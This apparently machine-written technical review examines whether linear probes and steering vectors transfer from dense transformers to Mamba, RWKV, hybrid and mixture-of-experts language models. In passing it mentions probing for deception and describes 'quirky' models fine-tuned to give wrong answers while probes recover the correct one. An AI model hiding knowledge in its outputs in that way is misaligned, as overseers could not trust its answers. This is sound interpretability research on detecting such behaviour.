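# Linear concept representations in state-space, recurrent and mixture-of-experts language models

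## The claim, and how the architectures differ

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. It revises these vectors layer by layer, then uses the final version to score every token that might come next. The intermediate vectors are called activations. Some directions in the space of activations correspond to concepts people recognise, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a statement is true. These are called concept directions, and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts this way. Work on AI safety often relies on this hypothesis. Many methods for detecting deception inside a model, or for making a model flatter its users less, look for a single direction and then measure or change the activations along it.

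Most of the evidence for linear concept representations comes from dense transformers, in which attention carries information between tokens and every token passes through all of the layers' weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists as an open problem whether the field's methods and findings hold beyond transformers. But the open models that people download have changed. Alibaba's Qwen team released the first Qwen3.5 model in February 2026. Three out of every four Qwen3.5 layers use a recurrence instead of full attention, and several sizes send each token through a few of many small networks called experts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes two models that also use experts and replace most attention layers with Mamba, a recurrent design. Probes and steering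 methods for these models therefore rely on results from networks built differently. Whether those results carry over depends on which version of the claim one tests and what changed in the network.

### Weak and strong forms

The weak form of the hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to directions. The strong form holds that all of them do. Under the strong form, as Barez and colleagues write it, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions:

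h(x) ≈ α_1 φ_1 + α_2 φ_2 + …

Here h(x) is the activation for input x, each φ_i is the direction for a concept, and α_i is the strength of that concept in x. Papers differ on how many features the claim covers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which covers only "some features", from a strong version, which covers "all or the vast majority".

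Finding clean directions for ten concepts in a Mamba model would support the weak form of the hypothesis for Mamba, but it would do little to support the strong form, which also covers every untested concept. A single concept that the model demonstrably encodes some other way is enough to refute the strong form, and researchers have reported such cases in transformers. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. For a new architecture, it is therefore worth asking which concepts have directions and how clean those directions are.

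*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) summarises a stricter formulation by Park and colleagues. This version adds that concepts which do not logically interfere allow independent interventions, and that some way of measuring angles (a "causal inner product") puts such concepts at right angles. Neither claim follows from the existence of directions, so finding a direction for every concept tested does not test either one. The reported angle between two concept directions also depends on the choice of inner product, and most experiments use the ordinary one without discussing that choice.

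### Three things "linear" can mean

Papers use the word for at least three findings, and each needs its own test. The labels readable, steerable and parallel keep them apart.

A concept is readable if a linear probe can predict it. A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·h + b from an activation h, using a weight vector w and an offset b learned from labelled examples. It predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive.

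A concept is steerable if adding a vector to the activations during a run changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The added vector is a steering vector. A common way to get one is the difference of means, which for layer ℓ is

v_ℓ = E[h_ℓ | concept present] − E[h_ℓ | concept absent]

where E stands for the average over a set of examples. The run then continues from h_ℓ + λ v_ℓ, and the multiplier λ sets the strength and sign of the push. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, computed such vectors from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-way multiple-choice question, for example whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and they differ only in the answer letter. The activations come from the position of that letter, and λ usually lies between −3 and 3.

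A concept is parallel if the difference vectors of its pairs all point in roughly the same direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measures this as the average cosine between each pair's difference vector and the mean difference vector. A value of 1 means they all point in exactly the same direction.

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows that a concept can be readable and have parallel difference vectors without being steerable. Let the first number be +1 for French text and −1 for English, let the second represent something else, and suppose the later layers use only the second. A probe on the first number is always right, but adding (10, 0) to the activation doesn't change the output. If the members of each French–English pair differ only in language, every difference vector is (2, 0), so the vectors are perfectly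 parallel. Something similar can happen in a real network whenever the activations contain a property of the input that the rest of the computation ignores.

If the second number varies within pairs, one French–English difference might be (2, 3) and another (2, −3). The probe on the first number still makes no errors, but the cosine between the two differences is −5/13, about −0.38, so they point in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine with the mean difference is only 0.55. Readability is therefore weak evidence that the same vector describes the change in every sentence.

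The best vector for reading a concept may differ from the best vector for steering it, even when both are possible. Suppose the activation is (c + n, n), where c = ±1 encodes the concept and n is a large random quantity unrelated to it. The ideal probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels n. The difference of means is (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) changes c from −1 to 1 and leaves n alone, while adding the probe weights makes the same change to c but also lowers n by 1. A failed attempt to steer with probe weights is therefore weak evidence against a concept direction.

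Steering can also succeed regardless of what the model had encoded. At the last layer, adding the vector the model uses to score a word raises that word's score by arithmetic alone.

In practice the properties tend to go together. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six instruction-tuned transformers from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 datasets of personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as the slope relating λ to the model's preference for the desired answer over the undesired one. Across datasets and layers, steerability correlated with the parallelism of the difference vectors at between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model. A simple signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the spread within each class, correlated with steerability about as strongly or slightly more so. As they point out, these are correlations, and a third factor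 might drive both quantities. Steering success also varied by concept within this single architecture, and any difference between architectures has to be distinguished from that variation.

### What a transformer layer does

Nearly all the models in question share one template. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, write a layer as two additions:

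u = h + Mixer(Norm(h))

h_next = u + FFN(Norm(u))

The vector h at each token position is the residual stream. Each part of the network works on a normalised copy of h, rescaled to a standard size, and adds its output back to h. The sequence mixer moves information between positions, and the feed-forward network (FFN) then works on each position separately. The architectures below change the mixer, the FFN or both.

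In a dense transformer the mixer is attention. Each position produces a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying its vector with learned matrices, and the output at position t is a weighted average over the current and all earlier positions:

y_t = Σ_(j ≤ t) a_tj v_j, with a_tj proportional to exp(q_t·k_j / √d)

where d is the length of a key. A layer runs several such heads in parallel and adds up their contributions. Nothing is compressed: the model keeps every earlier key and value, and the cost of comparing all pairs of positions grows with the square of the text's length. The feed-forward network is a matrix, a simple non-linear function applied to each entry, and a second matrix: W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.

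That entry-by-entry function makes the individual units inside the feed-forward network special. No such function acts on the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues note, so a concept there may lie along any direction and need not match a single coordinate.

### Recurrent layers

A recurrent mixer replaces the growing list of keys and values with a recurrent state of fixed size. In Mamba, which belongs to the family of state-space models, the layer updates its state s at each token and then reads it out:

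s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t

In words: shrink the old state, add something from the current input x_t, and compute the output from the result. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every token, so they could not decide what to keep on the basis of content. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made B_t and C_t functions of the current input, along with a step size Δ_t. The matrix A itself stays fixed after training, but the decay A_t = exp(Δ_t A) varies through the step size. In the simplest case the whole update reduces to

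s_t = (1 − g_t) s_(t−1) + g_t x_t

with a gate g_t between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Near 1 it wipes the state and stores the current input; near 0 it skips the token. Each channel of the layer runs its own small recurrence, and the matrix A is diagonal, so every entry of the state decays separately. By the argument about feed-forward units above, the individual entries of Mamba's state should be special in a way that coordinates of the residual stream are not.

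Two other uses of the word "linear" cause confusion here, and neither is evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The update is linear in the state if A_t and B_t are held constant, but they change with every token, so the map from text to state is not linear. In "linear attention", discussed below, the word means that computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Gu and Dao also departed from the two-step template in Mamba, merging the mixer and the feed-forward network into one repeated block that includes a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. Two Mamba blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer, so "layer 20" means different things in Mamba and in a transformer.

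RWKV, another recurrent family, is closer to the transformer. Each layer pairs a "time mix" module, a form of linear attention, with a "channel mix" module that serves as the feed-forward network. According to Paulo and colleagues, the main change from version 4 to version 5 was replacing the state vector with several heads, each with a state matrix.

The matrix-shaped state comes from a rearrangement of attention, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) derives step by step. Replacing the exponential exp(q·k/√d) with a product φ(q)·φ(k), for some fixed function φ, means the layer no longer has to compare the query with each key separately. It can add each product v_j φ(k_j)ᵀ to a single matrix S as it processes the text, and multiply S by φ(q_t) to compute an output. S has the same dimensions after ten tokens as after ten thousand. The drawback is interference,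 because every product stays in S and the values stored under similar keys get mixed together when the layer reads from it.

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent mixer in Qwen3.5, deals with this by forgetting and by correcting. *SlimQwen* (2026) gives its update as

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the token. Suppose the memory already returns an old value for some key of length 1, and a new value arrives for the same key. Plain linear attention would from then on return the sum of the two. With α_t and β_t close to 1, Gated DeltaNet first removes what the memory holds for that key and then writes the new value, so the key returns the new value almost alone. A smaller α_t fades the entire matrix. Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement, lets different key dimensions fade at different rates.

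These states are large. In the Qwen3.5 configuration that *ArchSpace* (2026) lists, keys and values have 128 dimensions each, so the state of one head is a 128-by-128 matrix of 16,384 numbers. A concept direction in that space is a matrix of the same size. Researchers can therefore look for concepts in a recurrent model's state as well as in its residual stream. Information can stay in the state for many tokens before a readout brings it into the stream.

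### Experts and hybrids

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves the mixer alone and replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones. A router scores the experts for each token, selects a few, and adds up their outputs:

MoE(h) = Σ_(i ∈ chosen) g_i(h) E_i(h)

where E_i is expert i and g_i(h) its routing weight. Many models add a shared expert that every token uses. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the subject of *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), selects 8 of 256 experts in each layer plus one shared expert, so that only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters act on any one token. Its residual stream is an ordinary vector of 2,048 numbers.

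The router switches between experts abruptly, which is new for a test of linearity. Two almost identical activations on either side of its threshold pass through different weights. Barez and colleagues point out that editing the activations at one layer, as a steering vector does, can change which experts run in later layers. It is then hard to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the rerouting.

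Hybrid models use different mixers in different layers. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers in ten groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Researchers can therefore compare recurrent and attention layers at nearly the same depth in a single model, with the same training data. Kimi Linear has a similar layout but uses Kimi Delta Attention in place of Gated DeltaNet, and Zamba2 inserts shared transformer blocks at intervals into a stack of Mamba-2 layers.

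In Nemotron, a "layer" is a single mixer or a single set of experts, roughly half of what the word means in Qwen3.5. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning started from the weights of an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 52 layers. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) breaks these down as 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and 6 attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) applies the design to a much larger model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token.

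### What stays the same

Despite these differences, the architectures share a basic structure. Every block reads from a residual stream and adds to it. After the last layer, a single linear map, the unembedding, turns the normalised stream into a score for each vocabulary token, and training adjusts the whole network to predict the next token. This shared structure allows researchers to apply probes and steering vectors to all these models without redesigning them. It also leads some researchers to suspect that the training objective and the linear readout together produce linear concepts.

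Each shared part has exceptions that a replication should check. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next widens the residual stream to four branches (Qwen Team, 2026, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*). Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes for a related design. OLMo3, an ordinary transformer, puts normalisation in a different place in the layer. The Mamba models that Paulo and colleagues studied use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, whereas the other models they studied use separate ones. The training loss is not always plain next-token prediction either. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a trillion-token stage in which Lightning was trained with a weight of 0.9 on matching a larger model's next-token probabilities and 0.1 on predicting the actual next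 token.

| Part of the model | Shared or different | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Shared, with recent exceptions | One vector per token, to which every block adds its output |
| Normalisation | Shared by most | Rescales the input of each block |
| Unembedding | Shared | A linear map from the final residual stream to token scores |
| Pretraining loss | Shared by most | Prediction of the next token |
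| Sequence mixer | Different | Attention in transformers; a recurrence in Mamba and RWKV; both in hybrids |
| Memory of earlier tokens | Different | A growing list of keys and values for attention; a fixed-size vector or matrix for a recurrence |
| Feed-forward part | Different | One network in dense transformers; merged with the mixer in Mamba; channel mix in RWKV; a few selected experts in mixture-of-experts models |

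## Choosing models and activations that can be compared

A difference between a Mamba model and a transformer is evidence about architecture only if the two models are otherwise alike and the measurements come from the same place in both.

### Matched pairs

Two models from different laboratories usually differ in training text, tokenizer, amount of training and size, and any of these could change a concept direction. A matched pair keeps these factors similar. A shared tokenizer also lets a researcher compare the two models' activations position by position, because both models split a sentence into the same tokens. *NinaXander* (2026), a study of connecting frozen models through a shared space, pairs RWKV-4-Raven-7B with the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b in this way.

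Pythia, a family of transformers that EleutherAI built for research, is the most convenient comparison for recurrent models. Gu and Dao trained Mamba with Pythia's tokenizer and on the same text, the Pile corpus, for the same 300 billion tokens. RWKV-4 also matches Pythia, except that it trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048. But Mamba generally performed as well as baselines twice its size, so a cleaner concept direction in Mamba than in an equally large Pythia may only mean that Mamba is the better language model. Adding a larger Pythia to the comparison helps separate the effect of quality from that of architecture. Mamba also uses the same matrix for input and output, unlike Pythia. When Paulo and colleagues read Mamba's early layers through the unembedding, they got the input tokens back, so early-layer differences from Pythia may come from the shared matrix rather than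 from recurrence.

Paulo and colleagues also paired Mamba-2.8b-slimpj with BTLM-3b-8k, a transformer trained on the same corpus, SlimPajama. They then fine-tuned both on the same chat data. The matrix problem remains, and the two models may still differ in tokenizer or number of training tokens, so both need checking.

The most closely matched models are small. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 models of 130 to 169 million parameters on the same sequences in the same order, with six random seeds per architecture. Each run lasted 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, less than 1% of the tokens used to train the original Pythia models. These models are better suited to studying simple concepts, such as a word's language or part of speech, than to studying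 truthfulness.

Among hybrids, the closest large pair is Olmo Hybrid 7B and Olmo 3 7B, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026, *Olmo Hybrid*) kept most of Olmo 3's design but replaced its sliding-window attention, which covers only a limited stretch of preceding text, with Gated DeltaNet. This changed three out of every four layers and left the remaining attention layers at the same depths. The hybrid has 30 heads per layer instead of 32, and 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion. The later stages of training differ more. The hybrid used a different data mixture and twice the batch size in mid-training, and the released version drops Olmo 3's position encoding. Comparing checkpoints from the end of pretraining avoids these differences. The hybrid also reached Olmo 3's score on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer tokens, so the two models can again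 differ in ability after equal training.

A set of models from the M-A-P research community allows a finer comparison. Su and colleagues describe models with five recurrent mixers at two sizes, in which from 0 to 24 of the 24 layers use attention. All models of a given size share their training text and optimisation recipe. Researchers can therefore test whether a concept's representation gradually becomes less linear as recurrent layers replace attention layers. Comparisons between recurrent designs should also use models with equal memory. For example, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives every recurrent model it trains a main state of 262,144 numbers per layer.

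A mixture-of-experts model can be matched to a dense model by its total parameters or by the parameters active for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B has 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) matches the active count by comparing it with OLMo-2 1B, a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters. Both models have 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, but they differ in training data, hyperparameters and length of training. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also matches active parameters where possible. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) instead matches total parameters, comparing OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B has twice as many layers as OLMoE and was trained on half as many tokens (2.5 trillion rather than 5.0 trillion), from a mixture with less code and mathematics. A result that holds in both kinds of comparison is less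 likely to be due to size.

### Recurrent models made from transformers

Some recurrent models began as transformers. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, converted Pythia-1B into a Mamba-like model in two stages. They first trained a linear form of attention to imitate the output of each attention block, then used the result to initialise a Mamba mixer and trained the model further. Everything else in each layer came from Pythia. The converted model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original.

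Finding Pythia's concept directions in this model would be unsurprising. Its feed-forward networks start from Pythia's weights, which already read and write particular directions in the residual stream, and the first stage trains the new mixer to reproduce attention's output. A recurrent model trained from scratch might have learned other directions, or none. A converted model can therefore show that a recurrent mixer can work with a transformer's directions, but not that recurrent models develop such directions on their own. The original and converted models should therefore count as one architecture when tallying how many show the same result.

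Training a model to match another's next-token probabilities constrains its outputs but not its activations, so the two models are less closely linked, though still not independent.

### Which tensor to read

Software libraries return several quantities that could be called "the activation at layer i". *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a paper mainly about why a refitted probe can still find a concept after an ablation, uses the residual stream immediately after block i and before any final normalisation. The steps for extracting this tensor differ between architectures.

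A Mamba block separately returns its mixer output and the residual stream from before that output is added. The stream after the block is the sum of the two, so storing only the residual gives the stream from one block earlier. Jiang measured the resulting relative L2 error, which is the length of the difference divided by the length of the true stream. It was 0.31 in the middle of the stack and over 0.90 at either end.

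In GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, the list of hidden states starts with the embedding, so the output of block i is entry i + 1. But the last entry is the final block's output after the final normalisation.

A two-block example shows both errors. Let the stream have two coordinates and start at (3, 0). Block 0 adds (1, 2) when a concept is present and (1, −2) when it is absent. Block 1 then adds (−1, 2) or (−1, −2). With the concept present, the two architectures would return:

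| | True stream | Mamba's residual alone | GPT-NeoX's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 0 | (4, 2) | (3, 0) | (4, 2) |
| After block 1 | (3, 4) | (4, 2) | (−1, 1) |

The relative error of Mamba's residual is 0.50 after block 0 and 0.45 after block 1. Worse, the residual for block 0 is (3, 0) whether or not the concept is present. A probe on it can do no better than chance, although the true stream separates the two cases perfectly. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the concept appears in Mamba one block later than it does.

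The last GPT-NeoX entry is the output of layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Ignoring the learned scale and offset, this turns the concept-present stream (3, 4) into (−1, 1) and the concept-absent stream (3, −4) into (1, −1). Their difference becomes (−2, 2), while the true difference is (0, 8). A steering vector computed from this entry would point 45 degrees away from the right direction and have about a third of the right length.

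Reading and writing must also use the same tensor. To set the stream after a Mamba block to a new value h′, one can replace the mixer output with h′ minus the residual, as Jiang does. One can quickly catch most reading mistakes by passing the recorded stream from the last block through the final normalisation and the unembedding, then checking that the token scores equal the model's own.

### Aligning depth

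Mamba-130M has 24 blocks and Pythia-160M has 12. Jiang compares them by fractional depth, the index of a block divided by the index of the last one. With blocks numbered from 0, block 7 of Pythia is at 7/11, or 0.64, and the closest Mamba block is block 15, at 15/23, or 0.65.

Layers at the same fractional depth in two models may be at different stages of processing. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia and Mamba to track how deeply brackets are nested. A probe could read the nesting depth within the first few blocks of Pythia, while in Mamba it became readable gradually. Showing probe results across all layers is therefore safer than comparing one pair of layers.

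Reporting only the best layer favours the deeper model, because it has more chances of a lucky score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show this for similarity scores between models. If a researcher searches M pairs of layers and reports the maximum, the part of the score due to chance can grow in proportion to √(log M). Going from 12 × 12 to 12 × 24 pairs raises that upper limit by about 7%, a small bias that always favours the deeper model. Choosing the layer on separate data removes this advantage. When several layers tie, it helps to have a rule fixed in advance, such as Jiang's, which takes the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a point of the best.

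### Equal lengths are not equal doses

Adding a vector of length 10 greatly changes a stream of length 20 but barely changes one of length 400. Paulo and colleagues left their steering vectors unnormalised because activation lengths differed significantly between their models, and vectors of the same length had different effects.

Noise thresholds are also hard to compare between models whose activations differ in scale. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations of OLMoE and OLMo-2 until a probe for moral content fell below 60% accuracy. Without noise, the best probe reached 99.0% in both models. The probes failed at an average noise level of 0.92 in OLMoE and 3.81 in OLMo-2. But the feed-forward blocks in OLMo-2 produce outputs that are 74 times larger on average, so Reblitz-Richardson treats the raw noise threshold as a measure of scale. The gap is therefore not evidence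 that OLMoE represents the concept less linearly. Where a model applies normalisation also affects the size of these outputs, so a replication should rule out that explanation before attributing the gap to the experts.

Comparisons between models are fairer when the steering strength is set as a fraction of the typical norm of the residual stream at that layer, or as a multiple of the standard deviation of activations along the direction. Neither method makes strengths exactly equivalent, so it is best to report effects over a range of strengths.

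### A few very large coordinates

Dividing by the stream's length can mislead, because a few coordinates may account for most of that length. Su and colleagues studied these unusually large values, called "massive activations", in hybrid models. They occur mainly at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention, most often the first token of the text. In Nemotron-H-8B, the largest coordinate at the sink averaged 245 across the recurrent layers between attention layers, compared with 17 to 21 at two ordinary positions. In the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it averaged 20 at the sink and about 2 at the ordinary positions.

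In hybrids, the size of these coordinates depends on where the attention layers are. Among M-A-P models with two attention layers out of 24, the sink's activation peaked just before an attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases, for every recurrent mixer and both model sizes. Su and colleagues traced one such peak and found that the attention layer largely cancelled it. With more attention layers, the peaks merge into plateaus, and in a full transformer the large values persist through most of the middle layers. Two models' activations can therefore differ sharply at the same fractional depth simply because one model is about to apply attention.

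Cosine similarity is especially sensitive to very large coordinates. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but without the first coordinate their cosine is −1. Leaving out the first token and punctuation avoids most of the problem, and reporting cosines with and without the largest coordinates shows how much remains. A difference of means also cancels any large value that is the same in both classes.

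These coordinates should stay in place while the model runs. Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero at the input to every attention layer in six hybrids, and average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. When they instead zeroed four random coordinates in two of the models, performance stayed near normal.

### Comparing distances instead of vectors

The cosine between a vector from Mamba and one from Pythia has no clear meaning, even when both vectors have 768 dimensions, because the two models' coordinates do not correspond. Similarity analysis avoids this problem by computing the distance between every pair of concepts within each model, then correlating the two lists of distances.

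Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, did this for 12 small models, using the 210 pairwise distances between 21 emotions. Rank correlations across five model families were between 0.74 and 0.92. All the models are transformers, so the result is not evidence about recurrent models, but the method can be applied to Mamba unchanged.

Comparing distances across models fails when nearly all activations in a model point the same way. The base version of Gemma-3 1B had an anisotropy of 0.997, where 1 would mean identical directions, and its distances correlated at only about 0.20 with those of every other model. Rescaling the distances afterwards cannot help, because multiplying all the values by a positive number or adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged. Jeong advises reporting anisotropy next to each comparison and treating values above 0.95 as a warning.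 Extraction settings also affect the results. In a related method that reads emotions from text the model generates, changing settings such as the number of prompts and the token position lowered the correlation between two sets of vectors from the same model to 0.02 or 0.03.

High similarity scores also need a baseline. Gröger and colleagues show that several common similarity measures give positive scores for unrelated representations, and that these scores rise with the width of the models. They correct for this by shuffling which item in one model is paired with which item in the other, recomputing the score many times, and counting only the amount by which the original score exceeds the shuffled ones. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the score for each shuffle must also be a maximum over layers. After this correction, much of the previously reported similarity between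 vision and language models disappeared, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained.

### A checklist of controls

- Compare a second training seed of the same architecture. If two Mamba models differ as much as Mamba and Pythia do, the difference between architectures means little. Michaelov and colleagues provide six seeds for each of their three architectures, and Pythia has nine additional seeds at each size from 14 to 410 million parameters. Repeating only the fine-tuning is a weaker control, since every run starts from the same pretrained weights.

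- Repeat each intervention with random directions of the same length. Some should also match the concept direction in how much the activations vary along them, because removing a direction along which nothing varies has little effect whatever it encodes. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction.

- Run the probe on an untrained model with the same architecture and tokenizer. Even random weights carry information about which words are in the input, and a probe may need nothing more. An early checkpoint is no substitute: after 0.4% of OLMoE's training, probes on the individual experts of its best layer already averaged 92.1% on moral content, against 93.7% near the end.

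## Finding a concept with linear probes and testing whether the model uses it

In April 2024, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI repeated three transformer experiments on Mamba and RWKV (*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, published 2025). One experiment steered the models with added vectors. The other two tested only whether information can be read from the models. One of these used a "tuned lens", which extracts a next-token prediction from each layer, and the other used probes to look for the correct answer in models trained to give wrong ones.

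### Reading a prediction from every layer

A language model normally turns only its final residual stream into token scores. The logit lens does this early. It takes the stream h_ℓ at layer ℓ, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ) W_U

This works badly if a middle layer stores its prediction along other directions than the ones the unembedding reads. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ for each layer:

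TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Suppose the unembedding computes the score for "dog" from the first coordinate, while layer 10 stores the same information in the second. The logit lens misses it, but A_10 can be trained to swap the two coordinates. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, so that the resulting token probabilities come close to the model's final ones.

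Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models (790 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4 model. In all four, perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers, and the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer.

Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the plain logit lens returns the input tokens in Mamba's early layers. Before the first block, the residual stream at a token is that token's embedding. The lens scores each vocabulary token by the dot product of its embedding with the stream, and an embedding usually has its largest dot product with itself. In later layers, Mamba and RWKV-4 had similar logit-lens perplexities. The tuned lens does not entirely remove the problem, as it still returned input tokens in the early layers of the smallest Mamba. At every model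 size, it also had higher perplexity on Mamba than on the other models at the same fractional depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the shared matrix is the cause here too.

These results are only weak evidence for concept directions. In a model of this size, each A_ℓ has millions of weights, so it can learn part of the prediction itself, such as which word commonly follows the current one. A prediction over the whole vocabulary also does not isolate any single concept. The lens is applied to the residual stream, but *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) also applies a Jacobian-based lens to Mamba's recurrent state.

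### Probing for the correct answer in "quirky" models

The quirky models give a sharper test because their output sometimes differs from the correct answer. Researchers fine-tune a model on a yes-or-no task so that it answers correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and makes systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They then train a probe on easy Alice prompts and test it on hard Bob prompts. If the probe had learned to predict the model's output, it would reproduce the model's errors on the Bob prompts, but if it had learned whether the answer is correct, it should remain accurate.

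Paulo and colleagues did this for eleven tasks, with one fine-tuned copy of Mamba-2.8b-slimpj and one of the transformer BTLM-3b-8k for each task. They tried seven linear probing methods:

- Logistic regression, difference of means and linear discriminant analysis use labelled examples. Discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means for the spread within each class.
- Logistic regression and difference of means can also use contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with each answer.
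- Contrast-consistent search and contrastive representation clustering use contrast pairs without labels. The search looks for a direction that gives the two answers opposite truth values, and the clustering method takes the direction along which the pairs differ most.

The scores are AUROCs, where an AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so chance is 0.5. Averaged over the eleven tasks, logistic regression scored 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM, and difference of means scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM. The label-free methods scored 0.71 in Mamba and 0.68 to 0.70 in BTLM. For logistic regression on contrast pairs, the paper's summary gives 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for BTLM. The 0.52 is probably a copying error, because BTLM's eleven task scores average 0.71 and its score on the last task is 0.52.

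A task tests for hidden knowledge only if the model answers well for Alice and badly for Bob. The next table compares the models' own answers on hard prompts with the difference-of-means probe.

| Task | Mamba's answers, Alice | Mamba's answers, Bob | Mamba probe, Bob | BTLM's answers, Bob | BTLM probe, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
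| Authorship | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Squaring | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

On the addition, subtraction and authorship tasks, both models answered worse than chance for Bob, but the probe still recovered much of the truth. This is good evidence that both architectures keep a readable signal for the correct answer. The capitals task adds little evidence because the models still answered correctly for Bob. On the squaring task, Mamba often answered correctly for Alice, but the probe was near chance for Bob in both models. Either fine-tuning removed the models' representation of the correct answer on Bob's prompts, or the representation remains in a form this probe cannot read.

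The averages do not show that Mamba represents truth more cleanly than BTLM. There was one fine-tuned model per task and architecture, and the gaps between architectures are much smaller than the gaps between tasks. A related test also went slightly the other way. Paulo and colleagues collected the probe outputs from all layers into one vector x and measured its distance from typical easy Alice examples:

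d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those examples. A large distance flags an unusual input, here a Bob prompt. With logistic-regression probes, this detector's average AUROC was 0.79 in Mamba and 0.84 in BTLM.

The training examples mattered more than the architecture. When contrast-consistent search was trained on Alice and Bob prompts together, its score fell to 0.54 in both models.

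### Linear maps from a subject to a fact

A probe answers one yes-or-no question. Recalling a fact requires a map with many possible outputs, for example from an athlete to a sport. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested whether a linear map can replace that part of the model's computation. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject, such as "Michael Jordan", and let F(s, r) be the vector from which the model predicts the object for relation r, such as "professionally played". The approximation is

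F(s, r) ≈ β J s + b

The matrix J contains the derivatives of F with respect to s, averaged over five example subjects. The offset b is the average of F − J s over the same examples, and β is a number that rescales the result. The researchers also limit the rank of J, the number of independent directions it can use. They choose the rank, β and the layer that supplies s by searching over several values.

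This is a stricter test than an ordinary probe. A probe's weights are fitted to labels, and the model may never compute anything similar, whereas J is calculated from how the model responds to small changes in s. If the map works for new subjects, the model's remaining computation for that relation is close to linear.

For each of 26 factual relations, Sharma and colleagues measured the share of facts that the model still retrieves when the linear map replaces F. The share exceeded 50% for 10 relations in Mamba-2.8b and for 11 in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer trained on the same text. This difference is too small to attribute to recurrence.

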